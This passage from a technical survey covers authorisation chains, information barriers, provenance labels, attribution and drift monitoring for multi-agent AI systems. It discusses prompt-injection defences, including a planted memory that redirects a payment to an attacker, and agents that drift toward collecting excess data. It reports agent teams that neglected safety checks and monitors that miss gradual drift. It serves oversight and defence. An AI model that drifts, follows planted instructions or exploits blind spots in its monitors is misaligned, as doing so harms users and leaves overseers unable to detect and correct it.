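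The server also determines whether to include the chain. If an agent sends Maria's token without proof of its own identity, the result can only be impersonation, so a company that wants the chain has to configure its server to require both the token and the proof. The standard leaves token security, including signatures, to each deployment. Usually the authorisation server signs the finished token. This signature shows that the server recorded this chain, but B has not signed anything to confirm that it asked C for this particular query.

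### Narrowing permissions at each step

Suppose A may read Maria's calendar, the customer list and invoices. B needs only the last two, and C needs only invoices. Each agent can ask for a smaller scope when it exchanges its token. Tallam would make this compulsory by defining an agent's authority as the permissions that everyone in the chain shares:

authority of C = P(Maria) ∩ P(A) ∩ P(B) ∩ P(C)

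where P is the set of permissions each party holds, leaving out any that have expired. If C may read payroll but Maria may not, C cannot read payroll for her. This extends Okta's rule for document searches to a whole chain. According to Tallam, existing policy engines typically consider only the most recent caller and so cannot apply it. The rule held in every trial of a prototype, and each decision took only microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

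The token exchange standard allows permissions to be narrowed but does not require it, and a careless request can be broader than the agent's developers intended. An agent that requests several permissions at several services in one token is requesting every permission at every service. Suppose it needs to read invoices in one service and delete old files in another. If it requests both in one token, it requests four rights, including the right to delete invoices. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

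Deciding what scope a task needs is harder. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) expect a planning step to turn a task, usually described in ordinary language, into a list of permissions, but they don't specify how. If B has drifted towards collecting more data than it needs, it will request a broader scope. The server can refuse whatever exceeds its rules, but it cannot independently determine what Maria's question required.

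### What the newer drafts add

Anyone can submit a draft standard to the IETF, and each version lapses after six months. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), from a June meeting of the group responsible for OAuth, record 32 drafts about agents and delegation in the previous six months. George Fletcher, who had collected them, said that agents need a more capable way to delegate than the "sub" and "act" fields provide, and called audit a gap.

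Kasselman and colleagues mostly combine existing standards. They give each agent one identifier, put the agent and the user in separate fields of the token, and bar the language model from accessing credentials. A tool that needs another service should exchange its token for a new one instead of forwarding the original. Audit logs must record the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the decision and an identifier that links the steps.

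*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that fixes the details of one request. Maria's token might contain "read invoices, customer 4471" and expire after a few minutes. Every program passes the token on unchanged, so the database can detect that B has asked about a different customer if it compares the query with the token. The draft leaves that comparison to each program. Because nobody can add to the token, it identifies the program that requested it but not the agents that handle it afterwards. A company may well need both transaction tokens and nested "act" fields, which record the request's route.

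Several smaller proposals try to improve the record of who acted:

- Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, would add fields to a transaction token. The April version on the IETF's website calls them "actor", for the agent, and "principal", for whoever set it to work. An agent working independently may omit the principal.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would make different kinds of token represent actors consistently.
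- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve and check a chain, which differ partly in how much of it the recipient may read.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a verifiable record of each delegation, intended to stop permissions from growing along the way.

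The draft *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) also deals with chains that cross company boundaries, and another draft, *Txn Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), deals with human approval.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange, Jones | Finished standard since January 2020 |
| Chaining across domains, Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved, and awaiting publication in August 2026 |
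| Transaction tokens, Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working group agreed; due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| Agent authentication, Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group, which continues it under a new name |
| Verifiable actor chains, Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft; June version expires 17 December 2026 |
| Approval challenge, Rosomakho | Individual draft; June version expires 27 December 2026 |
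| Transaction tokens for agents, Raut | Individual draft; May version expired 23 November 2026 |
| Actor profile, McGuinness | Individual draft; April version expired 1 November 2026 |
| Chain delegation, Liu and colleagues | Individual draft; March version expired 18 September 2026 |

A company can build on the first three with some confidence. The individual drafts are useful mainly as a list of what their authors think is missing.

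### A valid chain with a changed request

Maria asked only whether a customer had overdue invoices, but suppose A asks B for the customer's payment history. B has saved a note that finance staff prefer complete data, so it asks C for every invoice from that customer and from similar customers. Every token is genuine, the chain names the right agents, and "invoices:read" covers the query. The chain proves that Maria's request led to this query, but it doesn't prove she would have wanted it.

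A transaction token for customer 4471 could prevent access to other customers' invoices, but it would not stop C from exporting this customer's whole history. The service that issues the token works from details the requesting program submits, so the token protects A's interpretation of Maria's request rather than her exact words. If A wrote 4417 by mistake, the signature would keep the wrong number unchanged all the way to the database. Maria's name in the token does not prove that she made the request, because a program inside the company may start a transaction on a schedule and name the user it is acting for in an unsigned message. The token service must authenticate the program and check that it is entitled to do this, but each company writes its own rules for that check.

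Rosomakho's draft offers a more direct remedy by letting the database require a person's approval. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) explains that the database rejects the request and returns a signed description of the exact operation. The authorisation server shows this description to Maria or another suitable approver, and issues a token for that operation only if the person agrees. Maria would read "export 12,000 invoices" instead of B's summary of what it was doing, and no agent could change the description undetected. This suits large or irreversible actions better than routine queries.

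A valid chain also cannot show that B still behaves as it did when the company approved it, because B keeps the same identifier however much it learns. Kasselman and colleagues allow companies to check an agent's software and configuration before issuing credentials, but that check would miss B's saved note unless it also covered memory.

The record of earlier agents still helps with diagnosis. Suppose C's queries double in size. If only the queries arriving through B have grown, the company should examine B first. Without the nested fields, it might clear C's memory and then find that the problem continued.

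### Revoking one agent in the middle

Suppose the company disables B at 10:00, just after B has sent Maria's request to C. Under the token exchange standard, each exchange is a one-off event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the first does not automatically revoke the second. If tokens last an hour, C can wait until just before 11:00 to exchange the token it received from B, and the resulting database token can work until almost noon. With a token lifetime of L and k exchanges still to come, authority that passed through a disabled agent can survive for nearly

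(k + 1) × L

The authorisation server can shorten this period. In the token that C received, B is still the current actor, so the server could refuse to exchange it once B is disabled. After the exchange, the new token records B only as a past actor, which the database must ignore. The server could also ensure that no new token outlasts the one it replaces, which would reduce the limit to L. The transaction token draft permits a new token to outlast the old one, although the issuing service is told to weigh the risk and tokens are expected to last only minutes.

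To cancel an existing database token, the company has to send the database a message. DeCock, whose employer sells identity software, describes a common profile for such messages that was due for a vote by 10 October 2026. The company would still need a list of the live tokens that came through B, so its server would have to keep the chain for every token it issued.

### Chains that cross company boundaries

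Now suppose an outside accounting firm holds the invoices. Maria's company can't send the firm its transaction token, which is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules. The method of Schwenkschuster and colleagues works in four steps, as DeCock describes:

1. C asks its own company's authorisation server for a short-lived, signed grant addressed to the accounting firm.
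2. C presents the grant to the firm's authorisation server.
3. The firm's server validates the grant and issues its own token.
4. C uses the new token to read the invoices.

The firm relies on the company's server for the facts about Maria and cannot tell whether anyone has reviewed B recently. Under a related draft, the company starts from a transaction token and removes internal details before anything leaves its systems. This protects information about those systems, but it may also remove A and B from the record that the firm receives. After an incident, the company and the firm would have to combine their logs, which is much easier if both recorded the same identifier for the request. If the company disables B, it must also tell the firm, because the firm's token will otherwise probably work until it expires.

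### Who checks the whole result

Every agent in Maria's chain could do its own job correctly while none of them compared the answer with her question. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in teams that build software. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models.

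In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

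so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In a second task, they built a program to recommend news articles, where avoiding false stories conflicted with attracting views. The table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below those of single agents.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | False articles avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −17 points |
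| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −15 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −14 points |

For Mythos Preview, the 59-point gap means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so a company can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's strength or from one other task.

To find the cause, the researchers had a language model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. On Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on average, and the gap shrank to 3.9 points once the analysis took these behaviours into account. They therefore account for

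(24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 = 84%

of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They caution that the 84% is not a causal estimate, because they observed the behaviours and did not assign them. The labelling model also knew each run's final result, which may have influenced its judgement even though it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

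Naming a safety lead helped most on the sepsis task. The manager made one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety and let it change any file. This raised the teams' average score by 26 points, slightly more than the average gap, though Mythos Preview gained 79 points and Opus 4.1 gained none. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, nor did a group chat or having agents review each other's work. A written safety specification from the manager added 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious rather than by making them check more. The lead and the specification together added 32 points. On the news task, the lead alone added less than 2 points and the combination added 8.5.

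The sepsis score counts only the patients caught, so a program that treated everyone would get a perfect score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from spending more money. The experiments also used only Claude models.

In Maria's chain, A is the natural lead because it received her original question and could compare the final answer with it before passing the answer on. But the lead in the experiment could alter everyone's work, which conflicts with narrowing permissions at each step. A company could instead let A withhold the result and cancel the tasks it had delegated, without letting it read the database. Nobody has tested whether this weaker authority would be enough. A would also need the most frequent review, because the chain would lose its check if A drifted.

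## Tracing information through a chain of AI-to-AI messages

A delegated token can show whose authority was used to access a database, but not where the information in an agent's answer came from. Banks had this problem with people long before they had agents. A bank that advises a client on a confidential takeover has to keep the news from its own traders, who could use it illegally, so it separates the two departments with an information barrier. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, each department has an agent. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the confidential data. The exchange may have breached the barrier even though each agent stayed within its own permissions.

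Information can also leak the other way, in the request, and it becomes harder to recognise once another agent has summarised it.

### A takeover hidden in a sector note

Suppose the advisory agent reads a file about a client's plan to buy Harbour Foods, an invented company. It needs background on the food industry, so it asks a summary agent that serves the whole bank. The summary agent writes a sector note and sends it to every agent that follows food companies, including the trading agent.

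| | Deal file | Advisory agent's request | Summary agent's note | Trading agent's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Client plans to bid for Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods may receive a bid | Harbour Foods is a likely takeover target | Buy Harbour Foods |
| Origin | Client's finance director | "A client" | Missing | "Internal research" |
| Sensitivity | Advisory team only | Missing | Missing | Missing |
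| Purpose | Valuing the bid | Background for a valuation | Sector research | Trading |
| Reliability | Board has not decided | "May" | "Likely" | Treated as fact |

Each step looks reasonable by itself. A filter that searches messages for the deal's code name would find nothing, and the note's wording doesn't show where the information came from, because a newspaper could have printed the same sentence.

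For direct messages between the departments, Kaptein and colleagues propose a simple policy. A program outside the agents keeps a ledger of the barriers that each task has touched. If the ledger shows that an agent has read data from one side of a barrier and the agent then proposes an action involving the other side, the policy returns 1, meaning a certain violation. They say that nobody can evaluate this policy from one agent's path alone. That isn't quite right for direct messages, since the advisory agent's path contains both the reading and the proposed message. The ledger becomes necessary when the summary agent relays the information, because that agent never opened the deal file and its own path shows no violation.

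Even then, the ledger helps only if the barrier's tag moves to the summary agent along with the request. Kaptein and colleagues leave open what should pass between agents. They suggest that, at a minimum, the tags and the highest sensitivity level from a helper's work should pass back to the agent that delegated it. That would cover replies but not requests. In their software, ledger updates also take a moment to reach every copy, so the software can miss a violation when many agents act at once. The policy also blocks harmless messages. After reading one deal file, the advisory agent can't even tell the trading agent that a meeting has moved.

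### How a claim changes over five summaries

The drift from "may" to "likely" in the example is invented, but researchers have measured something similar. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through a chain of five small language models. They chose claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Each model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it had nothing to verify the claim with. In one version, the models passed on plain text. In the other, they received and returned a structured record with the claim, its source, its evidence, its support status and its history.

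| Stage and model | Claim unchanged, plain text | Claim unchanged, with record | Complete record returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Qwen | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2, Gemma | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, Llama | 79.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 4, Mistral | 41.6% | 95.8% | 64.6% |
| 5, Granite | 31.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% |

By the end of the plain-text chain, 20.7% of the outputs contradicted the original claim. When the same model filled all five places, the loss was smaller, with 62.7% of claims unchanged at the end.

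The order of the models was fixed, so the sharp fall at stage four may be due to Mistral or to the three summaries before it. The inputs were also single claims, which a model can "summarise" perfectly by copying, whereas a real summary has to leave something out. The record may have worked partly by turning the task into filling in a form with a space for the claim, but Cao and Dou did not test the record's parts separately.

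For the last column, Cao and Dou compared each model's record with what that model had received, so the 99.9% at stage five does not mean that 99.9% of the records survived the whole chain. At most 64.6% did, because the others were incomplete at stage four. A company that wants such a record should have an ordinary program copy the fields from message to message and let the model write only the text.

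A record of this kind concerns whether evidence supports a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates this question from what happened during a task and what influenced its outcome. For example, a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting any claim. The main methods for following information between agents are tracing, labels and attribution, which deal with what happened and what influenced the outcome but do not check whether Harbour Foods is a takeover target.

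### A common identifier for linked messages

Distributed tracing comes from large websites, where one click may set off work in dozens of programs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start, end and outcome. *A²E* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, uses spans for model calls and tool calls, and links each span to the one that led to it. Between agents, tracing works like this:

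1. The advisory agent's software starts a trace and gives it an identifier.
2. When the agent sends a message, the software attaches the trace identifier and the identifier of the current span.
3. The recipient's software reads both and opens a new span in the same trace, with the sender's span as its parent.
4. Each agent's software exports its spans, and a collector assembles them into a tree.

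*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) applies the second and third steps to handovers between a planning agent and a coding agent. Two common standards divide the work. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), W3C Trace Context defines the identifiers and how they travel between services, while OpenTelemetry standardises how programs collect and export the data. For the sector note, the tree might look like this:

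```
trace 7f3a
  span 1  advisory agent: read deal file
    span 2  advisory agent: send request
      span 3  summary agent: write sector note
        span 4  trading agent: read note
          span 5  trading agent: recommend purchase
```

A compliance officer who finds span 5 can follow it back to the deal file in seconds. But the officer would see the same tree if the summary agent had ignored the remark about a bid and relied on published reports. *AOS* says more generally that a span for an outside request need not identify the sources in the model's context, the authority behind the request or the reason for it.

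The tree can also have gaps. *ExecWeave* (2026) explains that software can put almost any fact in a span, but a tool leaves no span if its developers never added tracing. A span may also record what a program declared it would do, which can differ from what it did. *ExecWeave* therefore adds observations from the operating system, which can include file changes that no span records. Some working systems haven't yet connected their agents' traces. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes one in which each agent writes its own log, so the logs have to be joined afterwards to follow a request.

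### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to data and passes the label to everything derived from it. For confidentiality, the label can be a list of permitted readers. Suppose Ana and Ben, who work in the advisory team, may read the deal file, and they and Cem, a trader, may read a market report. A summary of both documents gets the readers they have in common:

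{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Cem} = {Ana, Ben}

The summary agent can't send its summary of the deal file to Cem or to an agent working for him, even if it has thoroughly reworded the file. Trustworthiness labels work similarly, and anything derived from an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

FIDES, a system by researchers at Microsoft, applies both kinds of label to an agent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it handles a request:

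1. A tool returns data with labels, for example "untrusted" for the body of an email.
2. If the data would make the label on the agent's context stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate model without tools extract something from it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool. Important actions need a trusted context, or outgoing data may go only to permitted readers, depending on the tool.

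The model can also read a variable's contents, but its context then takes on the stricter label. To avoid that, it can ask the separate model a yes-or-no question about the contents, since the answer carries too little information to contain a malicious instruction.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeL, another 2025 design, which fixes the plan in advance. One model turns the user's request into program code before it sees any outside data. A second model reads the outside data but can't alter the code. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy for checking that record. These policies can express more than simple labels, but somebody has to write each one correctly.

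Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some of the data contain attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks done | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
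| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had scored wrongly, including three against FIDES. The completion rates come from runs without attacks. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also compare it with an agent without checks, which completes 84.3% of tasks on average, compared with 50.0% for FIDES. The gap was smaller with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1.

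Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that FIDES, CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion by up to 30%, but they object to using an unprotected agent as the baseline. Companies rarely let such an agent take important actions without asking a person, so its high completion rate assumes that someone will grant any number of approvals. They built an agent on top of FIDES that takes the labels into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask a person to vouch for a source. If an email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

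These results are strong evidence that labels stop planted instructions. They are weaker evidence for the information barrier, because AgentDojo has no confidentiality labels and the researchers had to infer them, for instance by treating an email's sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it. But the check doesn't depend on why an agent sends something, so it should work equally well on an agent whose behaviour has drifted.

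FIDES controls the data an agent sends but not what others can infer from the agent's choices, and this gap matters for a bank. If the advisory agent cancels its weekly call with the trading desk whenever a deal is pending, the cancellation reveals the deal without containing any confidential data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent reads a secret.

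### How labels spread and who may remove them

Nobody can yet calculate which parts of a model's input ended up in its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of everything that went in. An agent that remembers its work therefore becomes more restricted over time. If 2% of the requests to the bank's summary agent contain deal data, and its context never resets, the chance that it can still write for the trading desk after 100 requests is

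0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents that pass data to one another. They counted a tool call as restricted if it introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With five working agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the restricted share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents had direct links, because the coordinator picks up every label that passes through it. Adding agents reduced the spread, because each has its own context, but it created more links to monitor. If every agent can reach every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents helped in every arrangement.

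The simulation contained no language models, and each label was either high or low, so its percentages won't apply to a real company. Its main conclusion, that companies will sometimes have to remove labels, should hold more widely, because even the best arrangement restricted many calls.

A company could let a model decide whether a text still contains anything confidential. That model would itself need access to the deals to recognise a disguised one, and it would have to be right about every text. Like any other model, it might drift or follow a planted instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels that estimate how much a text reveals about its source. The company would still have to decide how much is too much, which is difficult when one word can reveal a takeover.

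It is safer to regenerate an answer than to judge its text. Costa and colleagues mention work in which a program finds the inputs that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again using only those. If the advisory agent's request had no real effect on the sector note, the summary agent can rewrite the note from public reports alone, and the new note needs only their labels. If the note gets worse without the request, a person has to decide. Similarly, Kolluri and colleagues' agent can ask a user to vouch for untrusted data but not to lift confidentiality in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

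### Estimating what influenced an output

Labels cover everything that might have influenced an output, while attribution tries to find what actually did. The simplest attribution method, called leave-one-out, removes one input at a time and measures how the output changes. Suppose the trading agent recommends Harbour Foods with a probability of 0.90. Removing the sector note lowers the probability to 0.20, while removing only the price history lowers it to 0.85. The note has an influence of 0.70 and the price history 0.05, so the compliance officer should look at the note.

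The method fails if two inputs contain the same news. If a forwarded email also mentioned the bid, the agent could still learn of it after either the email or the note was removed, so both would score close to zero. Removing inputs in pairs would reveal this, but with 41 inputs there are 820 pairs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists approximations that need less computation, such as measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, and studies how few model calls are enough to estimate every leave-one-out score.

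In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out that one action can have several explanations. The answer to "Why did the agent cancel the booking?" may be in a policy, while the answer to "Where did it get the booking number?" is in the customer's message. They wrote 1,396 audit questions about recorded agent runs, each with one correct source. Leave-one-out needed about 41 passes through a model per question, and a method based on random removals needed 64. Their method needs three passes through each of three small models, and uses another model to choose when the three disagree. It found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model.

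An error rate above one in three is too high for accusing anyone of insider dealing. It also grows along a chain. If an investigator has to trace three hops and each result is correct 64.5% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is correct only

0.645³ ≈ 27%

of the time. A correct answer in this benchmark is also a step that visibly introduced the information, which need not be what moved the model internally.

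Finding the agent responsible for a failure is hard too. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested models of that year on this task. When they read a whole log at once, they named the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases but the right step in at most 14%. When they went through the log step by step, they named the right step in up to 26% of cases but the right agent in at most 35%.

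To trace habits learnt through memory, *DriftGuard* neutralises one remembered item at a time and replays the rest of the task. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks ordinary but makes the agent send the payment to an attacker. Only a replay can show which memory is harmful. Checking all five takes five replays for each action, which is too slow while a customer waits. *DriftGuard* therefore runs the replays in advance and trains a smaller model to predict their results. The predictions are fast but may become less accurate as the agent's memories grow less like the training examples.

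### Information that returns in a later task

Suppose the summary agent saves "Harbour Foods likely to be bought" in its memory on Monday, and on Thursday the trading agent asks it about food companies. Thursday's request starts a new trace with no link to the deal file. Like the sensitivity label in the customer-records example, Monday's barrier tag may not carry over to the new task. Attribution can then lead back to the note in memory, but not to the file behind it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives an example within a single task, in which an outdated memory enters at step 3 and causes a failure at step 18. It adds that spans do not record how fresh a memory is.

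*Flowsh* (2026), a command line for agents, stores each file's label in the file system's metadata, so the label is still there when a later session opens the file. Programs outside its protected environment can change the labels, so the company has to trust those programs.

Girrens and Wang go further with their own system, SPA, which saves results with their labels. The model that plans the next task receives only a description of each result. Its plan can use a saved invoice, but the model never reads the invoice and so can't follow an instruction hidden in it. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases on a version of AgentDojo with linked tasks. The label checks also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because useful work often depends on outside information, such as invoices that strangers email to a company.

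*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that reconstructs the missing links between what an agent read and what it did. It builds a graph of what the agent read, saved and retrieved across sessions. It compares the meaning of texts, so it can match a paraphrase to its source. When the texts don't match, it checks whether the agent would have taken the same action without the source. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. But the researchers wrote the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was built to find, and FIDES was built to block actions rather than reconstruct them. NeuroTaint also needs the complete log, including the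 model's reasoning, and reports a leak only after it has happened.

None of these repairs works for information that an agent has absorbed through retraining. If the bank trained the summary agent on deal files, the only safe option would be to label the whole model.

### Logs that few people may read

Complete logs create their own privacy problem. A central trace that joins the advisory and trading agents contains both halves of the secret, so an engineer who opens it to repair the trading agent may learn about the bid, despite the barrier that the log was meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest letting many auditors see the record of times, labels and decisions, while keeping the content under stricter control for investigating incidents.

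The first tier can still reveal too much, because a file name may contain the target's name. Replacing the name with a hash, a fixed code calculated from the text, gives little protection if there are few possible names. Somebody could hash the names of 2,000 listed companies in well under a second and look for a match. The bank would need to include a secret key in the calculation, or use random identifiers and keep a separate list of what they stand for.

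Tracing is harder when partner companies are involved, because each company's logs contain its own customers' secrets and it may refuse to share them. Kaptein and colleagues limit their framework to one organisation and leave questions of trust and liability between companies for later. If a partner does share a log, the recipient has to know that nobody has edited it. Tallam's prototype includes records that reveal tampering, but Wang and colleagues found few reports of such protection in the systems they surveyed. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the whole chain, from the first source to the final action.

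### What a full solution would have to guarantee

For the bank to rely on a tracing system in place of separation, the system would have to guarantee that:

- every message, file and memory that passes between agents leaves a record, which a program outside the agents writes;
- limits on who may read something survive paraphrase, summary, storage and retraining, and only a named person or a tested rule can lift them;
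- an investigator can tell what an agent received, what changed its answer and what evidence supports its claims, with known error rates;
- a partner or auditor can confirm that the record is complete and unaltered without reading the confidential content;
- the agents can still do most of their work.

No system described here comes close to achieving all five. The first mostly requires engineering inside one company. The second conflicts with the last, as the results for FIDES and SPA show. The third will probably continue to rely on estimates, because an outsider can observe only what a model does when its inputs change.

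### Arrangements that work inside one company

A company can avoid much of the problem by reducing how much information it has to trace. The bank could run two summary agents, one for each department, with separate memories and no shared folder. Each would start every task with a fresh context, so a label would last only as long as the task that needed it. This design follows Gregory and colleagues' finding that concentrating sensitive tools in a few agents limits the spread. The trading desk would lose any useful research the advisory side produced, but a bank with an information barrier has already accepted that loss for its employees.

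Where the two sides must communicate, the bank can replace free text with a few fixed messages, such as a new meeting time or the number of a published report. A program labels each message with its origin, sensitivity, purpose and reliability, so no model can drop or reword the labels. The bank also has to limit the number of messages, as with any fixed format. If the trading agent could ask any yes-or-no question about a pending deal, 11 well-chosen questions would identify the target among 2,000 companies, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. Anything that doesn't fit the format goes to a compliance officer.

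Agents can write freely within each department, and tracing is worthwhile there because it adds little overhead. The bank can save the trace identifier with every note in memory and log the identifier again whenever an agent retrieves the note, which restores the link between Monday's task and Thursday's. Attribution can then help an investigator decide which of 40 messages to read first. An error rate of one in three is acceptable here because the investigator reads the message before drawing any conclusion.

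## Tests of continuous monitoring and run-time policies

An investigator can trace a message only after somebody suspects a problem, which took 72 days in the case of the false police tip. Continuous monitoring can shorten that delay. A program records how the approved agent behaved, compares its later work with the record and responds if the two differ too much. Researchers have tested several such monitors, mostly on simulated agents or planted attacks. The detection rates from these tests are a poor guide to ordinary use, when nearly every agent behaves normally and false alarms can easily outnumber real ones.

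### From baseline to response

A monitoring loop has five steps:

1. Before approval, the company runs the agent on typical tasks and saves a baseline, such as the share of actions that use each tool, the hosts the agent contacts and the number of records it reads.
2. A program outside the agent logs the same quantities while the agent works.
3. At regular intervals, the program calculates how far the recent log is from the baseline, for example with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
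4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program logs a warning, narrows the agent's permissions, requires a person's approval for risky actions or suspends the agent.
5. A person finds out what changed, then either repairs the agent or approves the new behaviour as the baseline.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the third and fourth steps as a standard problem in statistics. If Wₜ measures the evidence of change after t observations, the alarm sounds at

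τ = the first t for which Wₜ > b

A higher threshold b gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The alarm does not identify the cause, which may lie in the users' requests, the model, the tools or the supplier's safety rules.

### A frozen baseline in simulation

Fernandez, whose theorem concerns checks that have no baseline, also built a monitor that keeps one. It records the agent's tool shares and the average depth of its delegation over the first 50 steps, and never updates them. Each later score is

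D = 0.40 × change in tool shares + 0.35 × average tool risk + 0.25 × change in delegation depth

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the change in tool shares, and someone has to assign each tool a risk score between 0 and 1 in advance. In every test, the drift began after step 50.

| Test | Alarm threshold | Step at which the alarm sounded | Steps after drift began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mix, 300 steps | 0.20 | 256 | 206 |
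| Delegation depth, 300 steps | 0.20 | 130 | 80 |
| Riskier tool mix, 300 steps | 0.20 | 258 | 208 |
| The same three, 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 794, 336 and 802 | 744, 286 and 752 |
| Agent framework, six runs | 0.20 | 168 to 190 | 118 to 140 |
| Workflow program, one run | 0.30 | 59 | 9 |

Fernandez's summary gives the delay as 9 to 258 steps after the drift began. The 9 steps are counted from that point, but the 258 are counted from the start of the run. Delays in the 1,000-step runs were much longer than either figure.

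Measuring the delay in steps is misleading, because the number of steps depends on how quickly Fernandez programmed the change. In both the short and the long tool-mix runs, the alarm sounded about four fifths of the way through the change, when the share of safe tools had already dropped from 75% to roughly 27%. A company would want to know sooner. The score reacts slowly partly because it averages over the agent's whole history.

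The score also gives a weight of 0.35 to average tool risk, which it does not compare with the baseline. An agent approved for work with an average risk of 0.6 would therefore score 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 from this term alone, and would set off the alarm before its behaviour had changed. Fernandez reports no false-alarm rate, and no language model chose the tools in any of the tests, so the tests show little more than that the calculation responds to a programmed shift.

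### Slow change and moving baselines

Fernandez's decision to freeze the baseline has better support. Many monitors compare an agent with its own recent past, which avoids keeping an old record but can miss gradual change. Suppose Soto's research agent sends 10% of its searches to secondary services when the company approves it, and the share rises by one percentage point a week. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one, and sounds an alarm at five points, measures

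11 − 10 = 1, then 12 − 11 = 1, and so on

The alarm never sounds, even though the share rises 52 points over the year, to 62%. A monitor with the same threshold but a fixed baseline would measure a five-point rise in the fifth week.

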